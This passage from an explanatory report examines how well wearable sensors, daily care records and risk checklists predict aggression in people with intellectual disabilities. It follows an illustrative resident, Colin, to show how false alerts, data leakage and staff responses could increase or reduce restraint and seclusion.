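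The model did better for children with a clear record of being calm. It averaged 0.776 for the eight children who had a period that a clinician had verified as calm, and 0.665 for the other seven, whose calm moments were less certain. With so few children, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the problem in Colin's home, where nobody writes down when he is content.

The Vanderbilt team's long-term hope is a device that alerts its wearer, who could then take a break or use a coping strategy they have chosen themselves. If a resident could use such an alert, staff would not need to see the forecast. Colin might be able to use an alert that shows a picture of a quiet room on his wrist, although nobody has tested that.

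### Data leakage

The Vanderbilt team also ran an experiment that helps explain the much higher scores elsewhere in this field. When they divided the same recordings into training and test data differently, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.994 and its accuracy reached 97%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 97% accuracy for a model that would often be wrong.

Suppose a researcher cuts Colin's afternoon into five-second pieces that start one second apart, so that neighbouring pieces share four seconds. If she splits the pieces at random into a training set and a test set, nearly every test piece will have a close copy in the training set, and the model can do well by recognising the copy. This is called data leakage, because information from the test reaches the model during training. To avoid it, the Vanderbilt team cut each child's recordings into five consecutive blocks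 and tested on a whole block at a time. They also cite a comparison of 47 clinical studies of wearable sensors, in which the median error was 5.6% when researchers divided the data by recording and 13% when they divided it by person.

A model can also score well by recognising the person. If one patient hits out ten times an hour and another never does, software that can tell whose pulse it is reading will rank their hours correctly without finding any warning sign. In *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (2026), Romani, D'Mello and colleagues make this criticism of an influential 2019 study by Matthew Goodwin and others. The 2019 study reported an AUROC of 0.71 one minute ahead for a single model covering 20 autistic inpatients, but some of each patient's data could be in the training set and some in the test set. A later paper on the same 20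 patients reported 0.98, using a more flexible method. Romani and colleagues think this result is probably due to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the peculiarities of those patients' data.

The review found 13 studies with 188 people in total. Eleven reported that bodily signals were related to later behaviour, but only five built models that could predict it. Three of those five used the same 20 patients, so together they provide less evidence than five independent studies would.

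A home would want a model of Colin to learn from his own data, but the test should use his later weeks, because those are what staff would rely on it to predict. When Imbiriba and colleagues trained a separate model for each patient and tested it on sessions they had held back, the best method predicted all behaviours combined three minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.74. For aggression towards others, the AUROC was 0.56. These figures are probably a better guide to what a personalised system could do for Colin than the headline result of 0.80.

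### How much do the sensors add?

Romani and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of the 2023 study. Its best models used both the wristband data and the time since the last episode, recorded by observers. According to the review, the score for a model tested on new people fell from 0.82 to 0.56 without the observers' records, so predictions from the sensors alone were barely better than guessing.

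The 2023 paper supports most of this. The table gives the paper's scores for predictions three minutes ahead. A support vector machine fits a boundary between calm moments and moments before an episode, and a neural network can combine the signals in more complicated ways.

| How the researchers tested | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first 80% of each session, tested on the rest | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
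| Tested on new people | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Tested on new people, leaving out moments when an episode was already under way | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The 0.82 is therefore correct. The review also gives 0.85 as a result for new people, but that figure comes from the first row, where the model had already trained on earlier parts of the same sessions. The study's headline result of 0.80 comes from the same row. Scores were only slightly lower for new people, so recognising the person was probably not the main problem in this study.

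Scores fell more in the last row, where the researchers left out moments in the middle of an episode and measured the time since the last episode from its end instead of its start. Predicting that someone already hitting out will still be doing so within three minutes has little value as a forecast. The support vector machine, which had the best score in the other rows, lost most of its advantage over chance.

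The review's 0.56 for sensors alone is plausible. *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Potter, Everett and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the 2023 study, describes that study's sensor-only scores as going as low as 0.55. But 0.56 is probably nearer the bottom of the range than the middle, because Imbiriba and colleagues report that the other two methods often did better than the support vector machine using sensor data alone. Sensor data seem to help prediction somewhat, but much less than a record of when the person last had an episode.

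Performance also seemed to decline over time. Logistic regression's median score was 0.80 in patients' first three sessions and 0.64 from the 22nd session onwards. The later figure covers only patients with many sessions, who may just have been harder to predict. If the decline is real, it matters a good deal for homes, where a resident might wear the band for years.

### When one episode follows another

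Building on the finding about past episodes, Potter and colleagues used a model with no sensor data, only the times at which episodes began. They used the same 70 patients, 497 hours of observation and 6,665 recorded episodes.

They borrowed a method that seismologists use for aftershocks, called a Hawkes process. It assumes a low background rate of episodes, which jumps after each one and then decays:

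λ(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *αβe*^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ⱼ))

Here λ(*t*) is the rate at time *t*, *μ* is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier episodes at times *t*ⱼ, *α* is the average number of further episodes that each one sets off, and *β* controls how fast the effect fades. In one version of the fitted model, *μ* was about 0.023 a minute, *α* about 0.90 and *β* about 0.36. With those values, a patient who has had no episodes has an 11% chance of one in the next five minutes, and this rises to about 58% immediately after a first episode.

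The best version had an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting whether an episode would begin in the next minute, 0.81 for the next ten minutes and 0.78 for the next 25. A model with a constant rate scored about 0.50. Predictions of the number of episodes were less accurate. In a simpler version, the predicted number over 25 minutes was off by 56% on average, compared with about 270% for the constant-rate model. The researchers used a clock and a record of past episodes, and roughly matched what others had achieved with a wristband.

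Potter and colleagues estimate that earlier episodes triggered 85% to 95% of the others, and conclude that staff should concentrate on preventing the first in a series. This goes further than the data allow. If a resident has toothache all afternoon, he may hit out five times between lunch and dinner, and the model would count most of those blows as triggered by earlier ones. Preventing the first would not help unless somebody also treated the tooth. Differences between patients can produce the same pattern. One patient accounted for 26.5% of the recorded onsets, while 62 of the 70 together accounted for only 27.7%. A few episodes early in a session are therefore a good reason to predict more, because the patient is probably one of those who have many. The researchers plan a version of the model that allows for these differences.

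Such a model is least useful for predicting the first episode of the day, which is the one staff would most like to know about. Once a resident has hurt a worker, staff hardly need software to know that he is having a bad morning.

Ordinary staff observation may also help predict outbursts a few hours ahead. Mascia, Frering and colleagues (2026), in *Wearables and behavioral coding show promise*, studied 45 children aged 4 to 8 in an American mental health day programme, which is not disability care. Staff counted rough behaviour during three periods of the day. The likelihood of a severe outburst was 6% for children with no rough behaviour at the start of the day and 68% for those with two or more instances. Diagnoses, past trauma and other details collected at admission did not distinguish children who had frequent outbursts. However, the researchers grouped outbursts from the first two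 periods together, so some of the rough behaviour may have been part of the outburst it appeared to predict. Outbursts in the last period were no more likely after rougher mornings.

### Tomorrow's behaviour, and today's constipation

Forecasts of a resident's behaviour the next day use records that many homes already keep. Ferina, Kruger and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Problematic Behavior in Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Medical History*, analysed up to 18 months of daily records for each of 80 autistic residents of The Center for Discovery, all children or teenagers when their records began. Staff noted aggression and self-injury on every shift, checked about hourly at night whether residents were asleep, and recorded bowel movements on a standard scale from constipation to diarrhoea. The researchers added the weather, pollen counts and the phase of the moon, then tried to predict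 whether each resident would have an episode the next day.

A single model for everyone predicted poorly, so the researchers built one for each resident. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad days and the share of good days that a model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and the researchers regard 80% as the minimum worth acting on. The models reached 80% for about one resident in five (15 of 70 for aggression, 6 of 39 for self-injury and 16 of 72 for either).

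Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the test days at random. If a resident had a bad week, the model could train on the Tuesday and Thursday and then be tested on the Wednesday. The researchers planned to test the models on new data. For most residents who had episodes on more than 70% of days, or on fewer than 30%, the past frequency of their episodes was a more reliable predictor than the model.

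Bowel problems were the most consistent predictor, contributing to the models of nearly all the residents. Sleep and temperature also helped, and menstruation was important for predicting self-injury. The moon's phase improved the forecasts for some residents, but added little once the model included sleep. Models that used only bowel records predicted much less well than models that used all the records.

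The study does not show that constipation caused the episodes. A bad day could also upset a resident's digestion, and some medicines affect both digestion and behaviour. But pain is a plausible link between constipation and the episodes. Ferina, Dando and colleagues (2025), in their review *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism*, cite evidence that treating digestive problems reduces agitation and screaming. They also point out that antipsychotics commonly have digestive side effects, so a drug prescribed to control a resident's behaviour might be causing the bowel changes that now help to predict it.

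An earlier study of two residential facilities, described in the 2023 paper, predicted several kinds of behaviour from residents' sleep over the previous two weeks. Ferina and colleagues could not predict as much from sleep alone, possibly because the night staff recorded only how long residents slept and how often they woke.

These findings are valuable even if the forecasts are not. If constipation regularly comes before Colin's bad days, staff can treat it as soon as they see it on the chart, without knowing the probability that he will hit someone on a given day. A functional behaviour assessment could use the same pattern. An alert that gives only a risk score would omit the constipation, which is the one thing staff could act on.

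### Risk over a year

Long-term models are built for a different decision. In *The Development and Validation of Models of Risk for Behaviours That Challenge*, Groves, Davies and colleagues (2026) trained and tested several methods on 778 questionnaires about self-injury, aggression and destruction, completed by caregivers of children with developmental disabilities. They then checked the results against responses from another 121 caregivers, who answered at the start and again 12 months later. The best models correctly identified 83.5% of the children at risk. They predicted whether a behaviour would continue about as well as they predicted whether a new one would appear.

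This is one of the few studies in the field with a proper follow-up on different people. Its purpose is sensible because services could offer families help before a child starts hurting himself. But the 83.5% is recall, and families would also want to know how many children a service would wrongly label as future risks. That depends on the base rate and on the precision, which the researchers describe as "fair to good".

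The result also depends on caregivers' answers, which may reflect their exhaustion as well as the child's behaviour. A score that is reasonable to use when deciding who gets early support would be a poor reason to watch a particular child more closely at lunch.

### False alarms in a home

The classroom study by Kartha and colleagues reports enough figures to estimate how its forecasts might perform on a shift. The estimate is an illustration, because the researchers scored overlapping five-second segments and did not count alerts. Suppose the software makes one forecast every ten minutes during a resident's 16 waking hours, or 96 a day, and that five of those ten-minute windows come just before an episode.

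With a recall of 0.55, the software catches an average of 2.75 of the five each day. At a precision of 0.31, it sends about 9 alerts a day, of which about 6 are false. These false alerts occur in about 6.7% of the 91 calm windows.

If a different resident has only one episode a week, 671 of the week's 672 windows are calm. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the software will raise false alerts in about 45 of them and have a 55% chance of catching the one real episode, which works out to about 80 false alerts for each true one. The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

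| How often episodes occur | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five a day | 19 | 43 | 31% |
| One a day | 4 | 45 | 8% |
| One a week | 0.55 | 45 | 1.2% |
| One a month | 0.13 | 45 | 0.3% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row. A man who hits out once a month would set off about as many false alerts as a man who hits out five times a day, and almost all of his alerts would be false. In a home with four residents like him, staff would get about 180 false alerts a week.

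The provider could raise the threshold. But for half the alerts to be right for a resident with one episode a week, the software would have to miss no more episodes than before while making only about one false alarm in every 1,200 calm windows, about 80 times fewer than in the illustration. None of the software in the studies here came close to that. Actual software might do somewhat better if it treated several warnings in a row as one alert. It might also do worse, because the model learned from students who had frequent episodes and would probably be less accurate for people who have few.

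Kartha and colleagues argue that schools may reasonably accept many false alarms, because a missed episode can injure someone while a false alarm only diverts a teacher's attention. They add that teachers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts. The 2025 review by Ferina and colleagues describes a simpler system that alerted caregivers when a child's heart rate passed a set level. More than a third of its alerts were false or had no identifiable cause.

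False alerts will be harder to identify once staff begin responding to them. The forecasting studies of wearables and daily records all tested predictions against behaviour that had already been recorded, so no worker could have acted on an alert and changed the outcome. If Colin's worker gets a warning, gives him a painkiller and has a quiet morning, the software will log a warning with no episode after it. The painkiller may have stopped him from hitting someone, or he might not have hit anyone anyway.

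## Can a prediction lead staff to restrain more, or less?

A forecast gives staff time to act, which they can use to help a resident or to restrict him. The worker who gave Colin a painkiller could have given him a sedative instead, and the software would have logged the same quiet morning. In several psychiatric hospitals, nurses who scored patients' risk every day and discussed the scores went on to see less aggression and often used less coercion. On one Dutch ward, the same method was associated with longer seclusion and more forced medication. There seems to be no controlled evidence on how automated alerts affect restrictive practices in disability homes.

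### Two afternoons after the same alert

At two o'clock on a Saturday, the phones in Colin's home show "High risk, Colin, next two hours". He is due to go swimming at three. His worker has noticed that he left most of his lunch, and the football is on loudly in the lounge. She gives him pain relief, turns the television down and uses a picture card to show him that he doesn't have to fold the laundry today. By three he is standing at the front door with his towel, so they go.

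The following Saturday, an agency worker who has met Colin once gets the same alert. She cancels the swimming, locks the kitchen because of the knives, and gives him his as-needed sedative, which his behaviour support plan allows. He sleeps until dinner. Both workers can truthfully write that they responded to an alert and that nobody got hurt.

Even the gentler response can become a restriction. *Impact of Real-Time Stress Monitoring in People With an Intellectual Disability* (van der Nulft, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch resident who began to shake and yell, which made other residents yell too. A caregiver took him to his darkened bedroom, and he then relaxed, according to both the observers and a stress sensor. This was good support if he was glad to go and could come out when he liked. He might also have calmed down if staff had taken him there against his will and held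 the door shut, which would have been seclusion.

Staffing probably has the most influence on which afternoon Colin gets. The pool trip needs two workers, one to drive and one to sit with him. If one has called in sick, the other can cite the alert as a respectable reason to cancel. Sitting with Colin for half an hour also means leaving three other men alone.

Training matters because an alert usually gives no reason for the risk. In *User Requirements and Perceptions of a Sensor System for Early Stress Detection* (Adam, Meiland and colleagues, 2024), Dutch care professionals who discussed a planned stress sensor pointed out that it would not show what was causing the stress. They also worried about the many on-call and temporary workers who would have to use it. Such workers may not know a resident's habits, just as the agency worker could not have known that Colin normally finishes his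 lunch.

The response to an alert also depends on the plan's instructions. If Colin's plan lists the sedative under "signs of agitation" and doesn't mention his teeth, giving the sedative is the easiest response for a new worker to defend. If the plan requires her to check his mouth, offer pain relief and wait twenty minutes first, the same alert leads to those steps before any sedative.

Finally, fear of blame is one reason staff keep doors locked, and it may be stronger once a timestamped warning is on file. If Colin hits a child at the pool, an investigator can see that his worker knew of the risk an hour beforehand. She may therefore cancel trips when she gets a warning. Most of these cancellations would be unnecessary, but she would never find out which ones.

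Staff may expect blame. Daguman, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *Outcomes of Restrictive Practice Review Meetings in an Acute Mental Health Unit* that hospital reviews of seclusion and restraint have historically had a managerial or disciplinary focus. It is unclear whether alerts make disability workers more defensive.

### How restriction becomes entrenched

False alerts can lead staff to restrict residents when nothing was going to happen. In the earlier illustration, a resident with one episode a week set off about 45 false alerts a week. If staff locked the kitchen after just one alert in ten, they would lock it four or five times a week, although he hits out only once. His three housemates would be locked out too. Before the home bought the software, staff might have locked the kitchen only after he hit out.

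An early restriction can also cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent. For example, if Colin finds the kitchen locked and nobody can explain why in a way he understands, he may hit the worker standing at the door, and the system will then record its prediction as correct.

Research on forensic psychiatric wards, which treat mentally ill people who have offended or are thought dangerous, makes it plausible that a prediction could affect how much staff use restraint. *A Clinical Decision Support System to Prevent Aggression and Reduce Restrictive Practices* (Griffith, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that some staff responses raise the risk of aggression at particular risk levels. For patients at low risk, its protocol advises against as-needed medication and "limit setting" (restating the rules).

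Closer watching creates another loop, because staff record more of what they are looking for. Suppose Colin and his housemate Martin each become distressed 20 times a month. Colin wears a wristband and has a reputation for distress, so staff record 90% of his episodes. Martin spends much of the day in his bedroom, and staff record 50% of his. That gives 18 recorded episodes for Colin and 10 for Martin. Software trained on these records will treat Colin as almost twice as likely as Martin to become distressed.

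The alerts then draw more attention to Colin. If this leaves less time for Martin, and staff now record only 40% of his episodes, next month's file will show 18 episodes for Colin and 8 for Martin. Suppose a dentist then treats Colin's tooth and his distress falls to 12 episodes a month. Staff will record about 11 of them, so he will still look worse than Martin, who is distressed far more often. The file would show Colin as the calmer man only if he dropped below nine episodes a month, less than half of Martin's total.

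Martin loses out as well, because staff don't look for the cause of distress they haven't recorded. If the home buys sensors for everyone and the share of incidents recorded rises from 50% to 90%, the incident count will go up by 80% even though the residents' behaviour hasn't changed. A manager who doesn't realise this might respond with more restrictions.

Restriction also hides whether the forecast was right. Suppose Colin's system sends 100 alerts, and 16 of them would have been followed by an episode if staff had done nothing. Staff give him the sedative every time, and it prevents half of those episodes. Eight episodes still happen, and the other 92 alerts are followed by none. Staff can't tell which eight of those 92 were episodes the sedative prevented and which 84 were false alarms.

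The records don't show which 8 of the 92 quiet afternoons were quiet because of the sedative and which 84 would have been quiet anyway. A manager could count all 92 as successes, although the 100 doses prevented only eight blows. A developer could count all 92 as false alarms and retrain the software on them, which would teach it to ignore some genuine signs of distress. The manager's mistake seems more likely in practice, and it makes the sedative very hard to stop because the 92 quiet afternoons look like evidence that it works.

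A risk label can also change how staff interpret ordinary behaviour. The forensic wards in the study by Griffith and colleagues use the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a checklist of seven items that nurses mark as present or absent over the previous day. The items include irritability, negative attitudes and unwillingness to follow directions. A nurse who already thinks of a patient as high risk may mark "unwillingness" when he refuses a shower, though she would overlook the same refusal from someone else, and her mark raises his next score. If a home used this checklist, Colin would gain a point for turning his head away from the toothbrush.

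The label can also affect the mood of the person who reads it. Simons, Koordeman and colleagues (2021), in *Physiological Measurements of Stress Preceding Incidents of Challenging Behavior*, suggest that stressed staff may behave in ways that raise residents' stress and so help to maintain challenging behaviour. A worker who sees a "high risk" message at the start of a shift may stand further away from Colin, talk less and move faster, and Colin may well notice.

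Some models predict what staff will do rather than what a patient will do. Van de Sande, Noorthoorn and colleagues (2013), in *Association between short-term structured risk assessment outcomes and seclusion*, found that daily risk scales helped to identify psychiatric patients at high risk of seclusion. Non-Western descent was also a risk factor. Staff decide whom to seclude, so if they seclude some groups more readily than others, a model trained on past seclusions will reproduce that pattern and present it as the patient's risk. The link between descent and seclusion could have other causes, and patients' current condition accounted for most of the predictive power.

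The effect of a label on staff behaviour is hard to measure. Swinburne's *DASA Annotated Bibliography 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which emergency patients with raised scores on the DASA checklist on arrival were more likely to be in restraints or on sedating medication later in the visit. The checklist may have identified the people who were about to become violent. But if staff saw the scores, this may also have made them quicker to restrain patients.

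### The hopeful evidence from psychiatric wards

There is a serious case that prediction reduces coercion, based mainly on two trials on acute psychiatric wards, one Swiss and published in 2008, the other from Rotterdam and published in 2011. Both used the Brøset Violence Checklist, on which nurses mark six behaviours, such as confusion, irritability and verbal threats. The table lists both trials alongside three later studies. In the first two rows, the figures in brackets are for the comparison wards.

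| Study | Design | Aggression | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss trial | Four wards randomised to risk scores, five to usual care; three months before and three months during | Severe incidents per 100 patient days fell from 1.33 to 0.78 (1.12 to 0.95) | Coercive measures per 100 patient days fell from 2.40 to 1.75 (rose from 1.09 to 1.20) |
| Rotterdam trial | Two wards randomised to risk scores, two to usual care; 10 weeks before and 30 weeks during | Incidents per week fell from 4.9 to 1.7 (rose from 3.5 to 3.9) | Share of patients' time spent in seclusion fell from 4.2% to 1.7% (3.8% to 2.7%) |
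| Florisse and colleagues | One Dutch ward; 26 weeks before and 26 weeks after | No significant change | Average seclusion rose from 20.5 to 30.9 hours; forced medication rose from 75 to 86 uses |
| Griffith and colleagues | Two Australian forensic units that took turns using a score alone and a score with recommended responses | Odds of an incident 44% lower with the recommendations | Odds of as-needed medication 36% lower |
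| Hvidhjelm and colleagues | Eight Danish forensic units that started structured assessment at different times; 50 men | High Brøset scores 36% less frequent | Mechanical restraint 82% less frequent |

In the Swiss trial, nurses scored each new patient twice a day for the first three days. The form translated the total into a frequency, which for the highest scores was about a one in four chance that the patient would attack someone during the next shift. When a score was high, the team discussed a list of possible measures that included a walk outdoors and fewer demands, but also preventive seclusion and forced injections. The same score could therefore have led to either of Colin's afternoons. The researchers did not collect data on which measures the teams chose.

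Coercion fell by 27% on the wards that used the scores. But these wards started with more than twice as much coercion as the comparison wards and still used more at the end. Wards that have just had a bad three months tend to improve anyway. The trial also included five wards whose staff wanted the scores and refused to be randomised. Coercion there fell by 60%, so the effect may depend a good deal on whether staff already want to change. Sixty-two of the 86 eligible wards declined to take part.

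The Rotterdam nurses scored patients every day until discharge, and the team discussed the scores. Neither the number of seclusions nor the number of people secluded fell significantly compared with the other wards, but the time patients spent in seclusion did. One explanation is that daily scoring showed staff when a secluded patient had calmed down and could come out. Alert systems tend to leave out this encouraging use of risk scores because they report danger but not calm. A message that Colin has been relaxed for two hours and that the kitchen is still locked might help him more than another warning.

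The Rotterdam result has weaknesses too. The nurses who scored the risk also recorded the incidents, and they knew which group they were in. The groups also differed considerably, since 87% of patients on the scoring wards were there involuntarily, compared with 44% on the others.

Florisse, Delespaul and Didden (2020), in *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward*, repeated the Rotterdam method on a 22-bed ward and got nearly the opposite result. Seclusions became longer and forced medication more frequent, even though the second period had fewer admissions. There was no comparison ward, so some of this may reflect a more difficult group of patients, and a few very long seclusions could have raised the average.

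Their other finding is harder to dismiss. Nurses answered short questions on a phone at random moments during their shifts, before and after the change. The share of moments spent on administration rose from 26% to 33%, and the share in contact with patients fell from 30% to 24%. Nurses also felt more stressed and less in control. The scoring took about 28 hours of staff time a week. If that time comes out of contact with patients, scoring intended to prevent aggression may reduce the contact that prevents it.

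Griffith and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because both units already had the DASA score. In each of two phases, nurses on one unit saw only the score, while nurses on the other also saw a list of recommended responses for that level of risk. Nurses had two three-hour training sessions before their unit's turn with the recommendations. With the recommendations, they used more one-to-one support, reassurance, distraction and de-escalation. Seclusion fell from 22.3 episodes per 1,000 bed days in the months before the trial to 16.2, though the researchers did not test whether this could be due to chance. Physical attacks were too rare to analyse.

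Forensicare, the Australian service where the DASA was developed, acknowledges that the score predicts aggression well but does not by itself reduce it. The review *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* makes a similar point about the Swiss and Rotterdam trials, which combined scoring with discussion and so could not show what a score achieves alone.

The Danish result is the largest and probably the least reliable. Hvidhjelm, Brandt-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, studied a 20-item assessment that covers patients' strengths as well as their risks. They counted patients as receiving it only while they had a recent assessment. Units that lost key staff could not carry out assessments until they had trained replacements, so the comparison periods include times when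 units were short of experienced staff. Some of the 82% difference may therefore be due to those staff losses. The Danish government was also pressing hospitals to halve mechanical restraint during the same years.

### What carries over to a disability home

The trials took place on wards with registered nurses, psychiatrists and regular team meetings, whereas Colin's home may have one support worker on shift with a certificate and a phone. Patients on the Swiss wards stayed for a median of nine days, so a wrong label did not affect them for long, but Colin may live in the same house for thirty years. The hospitals counted seclusion, forced injections and straps, but none of the studies counted locked kitchens or cancelled outings, which are much closer to what happens in a home.

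An even bigger difference is that the nurses did the scoring themselves. To mark "irritability" on a checklist, a nurse has to go and look at the patient, and while she is there she may notice that he is cold or that another patient has taken his chair. Some of the benefit in the trials may have come from this daily check rather than from the score. A wristband produces a score without anyone checking on the patient. An automated alert could still send a worker to Colin, but only if she treats it as a reason to visit him and not as a sign that someone has already checked on him.

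The protocol's link between a level of risk and a short list of things to do is the part most likely to transfer to disability care. However, Griffith and colleagues warn that the checklist and the recommended responses would need validation among people with disabilities. For example, the protocol advises against reassuring forensic patients at moderate risk, but reassurance may be the right response to a frightened man who can say only a few words.

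### What Dutch staff did with a live stress signal

The research closest to Colin's situation is on HUME, a stress-detection system from the Dutch company Mentech. A sock measures skin conductance under the foot and a chest sensor measures the heartbeat. Software turns the signals into a green, orange or red light on a caregiver's phone. HUME detects stress as it builds but does not forecast a particular behaviour.

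*Effect of stress-based interventions on the quality of life* (Hesselmans, Meiland and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities at institutions in the Netherlands and Belgium. For the first month, staff could not see the stress signal. After that, when the phone sounded, they checked on the resident and did what they thought best, such as making contact, offering comfort or starting an activity. Some teams also used the measurements to plan changes, such as taking a walk together or moving a resident somewhere else for meals.

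Measured stress fell by 0.10 on the study's scale in the six cases where staff planned more closeness. It fell by 0.04, with wide variation, in the 25 cases that relied on live alerts, and hardly changed in the five cases where staff altered noise, objects or surroundings. The groups are tiny, but time with a familiar person may have helped more than an early warning did.

Stronger conclusions are difficult to draw because there was no comparison group, and putting the sock on a resident is itself extra attention. Data for the last month came from only nine of the 41 residents. The developers also adjusted the software during the study, so a fall in stress readings may partly reflect those changes. Caregivers rated both the residents' quality of life and their own, and after statistical correction only the caregivers' general well-being had clearly improved. Nine of the paper's 13 authors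 worked for Mentech. Most importantly here, the study did not count holds, locked doors or sedatives.

Van der Nulft and colleagues address the question more directly in their paper on the same system. Staff who filled in their questionnaire reported fewer escalations, less self-harm and fewer "fixations", a word that in Dutch care usually means holding someone or strapping them down. The paper gives no numbers for these. So the direct evidence that stress alerts reduce restraint in disability care consists of the impressions of staff who had agreed to use them.

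One case shows how restraint might be reduced. In Brainport Eindhoven's *HUME gives vulnerable people a voice by making their stress levels visible*, an interview on a site that promotes the region's technology companies, Mentech describes a young woman who had escalations, fixations and self-harm every day. After months of measurements, her carers concluded that she badly needed contact and hugs, and by the company's account the escalations stopped once she got them. This is a sales story without data, but it fits the finding about closeness. It also raises the question of whether she still needs the sock now that staff know this.

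*Improvements in Stress-Detection Technology to Improve the Quality-of-Life* (Hulshof, Chorbadzhieva and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that Mentech has since built for the behavioural scientists who work with care homes. The scientists can compare a resident's stress across days or weeks and see it beside events that caregivers have labelled. A specialist who notices on Monday that Colin is tense before every evening wash has time to ask why. That seems much safer than sending a red light to a worker who has thirty seconds to decide what to do.

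Live alerts could also point to something staff can change. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a review, describes a system tested with data from 63 people with dementia living at home. The system links the risk of agitation to conditions such as lighting and temperature, and clinicians can simulate a change to either before trying it. A worker who learns that the lounge is unusually hot and bright can start by cooling it and dimming the lights, which restricts nobody.

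### Ignoring alerts, and trusting them too much

Staff may not respond to a score at all. In one hospital audit covering 43 patients, nurses completed the DASA only about 59% of the time, and the most common response to a moderate or high score was no intervention. Staff at the Dutch facilities described earlier switched off devices that sounded too often, and the Essex inquiry heard that alerts had been muted before a girl's death. This is alert fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because so many have been false alarms. It protects residents from needless restriction, but it also leads staff to miss real warnings.

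Better design can help to some extent. At the hospital Griffith and colleagues studied, staff completed an earlier version of the DASA 60% of the time, although hospital policy required it. With the electronic version, completion rose above 85%. Nurses used more of the recommended responses, but they did not cut back on the ones the protocol advised against, and limit setting increased. The system recommended responses without warning against any. Griffith and colleagues think such a warning might help, but they note that staff in other studies resisted software that told them what not to do. If disability workers behave the same way, an alert that suggests a quiet activity may lead them to offer the activity and still give the sedative.

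Over-reliance is the opposite problem, and the evidence on it in disability care is mostly people's expectations. Adam and colleagues interviewed 44 people, including seven with mild intellectual disabilities, about the planned stress sensor. A relative of a woman with dementia feared that staff would look at the device and miss what was in her eyes. Others worried that staff would forget residents whose readings were calm. One care professional thought the signal might help her act earlier, but that on a short-staffed day she might find that "the stress I see on the phone just stresses me out more". Some relatives hoped the sensor would lead to less restriction, because staff who arrived sooner might be slower to give an antipsychotic.

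The risk that calm readings will falsely reassure staff deserves more attention than it usually gets. The classroom model gave no warning of nearly half of the real episodes. A worker who has learned to relax when her phone is silent will be less prepared for the episodes a system misses than she was before the home had it. Readings may stay calm while a resident is in pain that doesn't raise the pulse, or is frightened and goes still.

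The same worker can easily experience both alert fatigue and over-reliance. When Colin's worker has time to sit with him, she can see that he is fine and ignore the alert. When she is alone with four men and dinner to cook, she can't check, and following the alert is her safest option. She would then trust the software most when she is least able to offer him anything other than a locked door or medication.

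## Can AI improve behaviour support plans?

When a worker gets a phone alert about Colin, how she can respond depends a good deal on his behaviour support plan, which someone probably wrote months earlier. Many Australian plans are poor, and practitioners increasingly use AI to help write them. AI could make a plan more complete and find patterns that staff have missed. It helps much less if the plan is poor because nobody has spent enough time with Colin.

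### From a blow to a plan

A good plan starts with a functional behaviour assessment. The NDIS Commission's *Behaviour Support Assessment, including Functional Behaviour Assessment* (2026) explains what the Commission expects of practitioners. Only practitioners the Commission considers suitable may carry out these assessments for NDIS participants, but relatives and support workers can collect the raw data.

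After getting consent from Colin or his guardian, the practitioner learns how he communicates. She describes the behaviour precisely enough for any worker to recognise it, writing "hits the worker's forearm with an open hand" rather than "aggressive during hygiene". She records how often he does it, how long it lasts and how much harm it causes, so she can tell later whether anything has improved. She also records his quality of life and any restrictive practices staff already use.

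She then interviews people who know him, reads his medical records and perhaps uses a standard questionnaire about the purposes a behaviour can serve. Because these sources rely on memory, she also watches him in the places where he hits people. She trains staff to write down what happened just before and after each blow. The table shows what she might find and how each finding could change his support.

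| Part of the assessment | What she finds | Change in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting event: something hours or days earlier that makes the behaviour more likely | Colin hits more often after a bad night or an unfinished lunch | Staff check for pain after a bad night and can postpone brushing |
| Trigger: what happens just before | The brush touches the left side of his mouth | Staff leave that side alone until a dentist has seen him |
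| Maintaining consequence: a response that makes the behaviour likelier next time | The worker stops brushing | The worker stops when he turns his head, before he has to hit |
| Function: what he gains or escapes | He escapes brushing on the left side | Staff teach him to hand over a "stop" card |

The card has to be "functionally equivalent" to hitting, meaning it gets Colin the same result. If workers keep brushing after he hands it over, he will learn that only hitting works.

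If a practitioner looks no further than "escapes brushing", the plan could reward Colin for sitting still and teach him to tolerate an abscess. The Commission therefore tells practitioners to ask when the person last saw a dentist. If a dentist treats the tooth, Colin may not need most of the plan.

The practitioner also considers these findings in the context of Colin's life, a step known as formulation. High staff turnover might matter, for example, because each new worker has to learn that Colin means "stop" when he turns his head. Her explanation of the behaviour is a hypothesis, and she should reconsider it if Colin has the card and keeps hitting people. She should also review the assessment at least once a year.

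### Does positive behaviour support work?

In *Clinical outcomes of staff training in positive behaviour support*, Hassiotis, Poppe and colleagues (2018) randomised 23 community intellectual disability services in England. Health staff at 11 services attended six days of workshops on positive behaviour support, then worked with participants and their carers. The other 12 services continued with usual care. The analysis covered 245 adults, 43% of them in residential homes and 28% in supported living.

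Over 12 months, scores on a standard checklist of challenging behaviour fell from 61.8 to 54.0 in the services with training and from 68.5 to 59.2 in the others. After adjustment, the difference was about 2 points in favour of training, with a confidence interval from almost 9 points better to 4.5 points worse. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of roughly 13 points, and the interval rules out an effect that large. Around two-thirds of participants in each group took antipsychotics throughout. The trial did not measure restraint.

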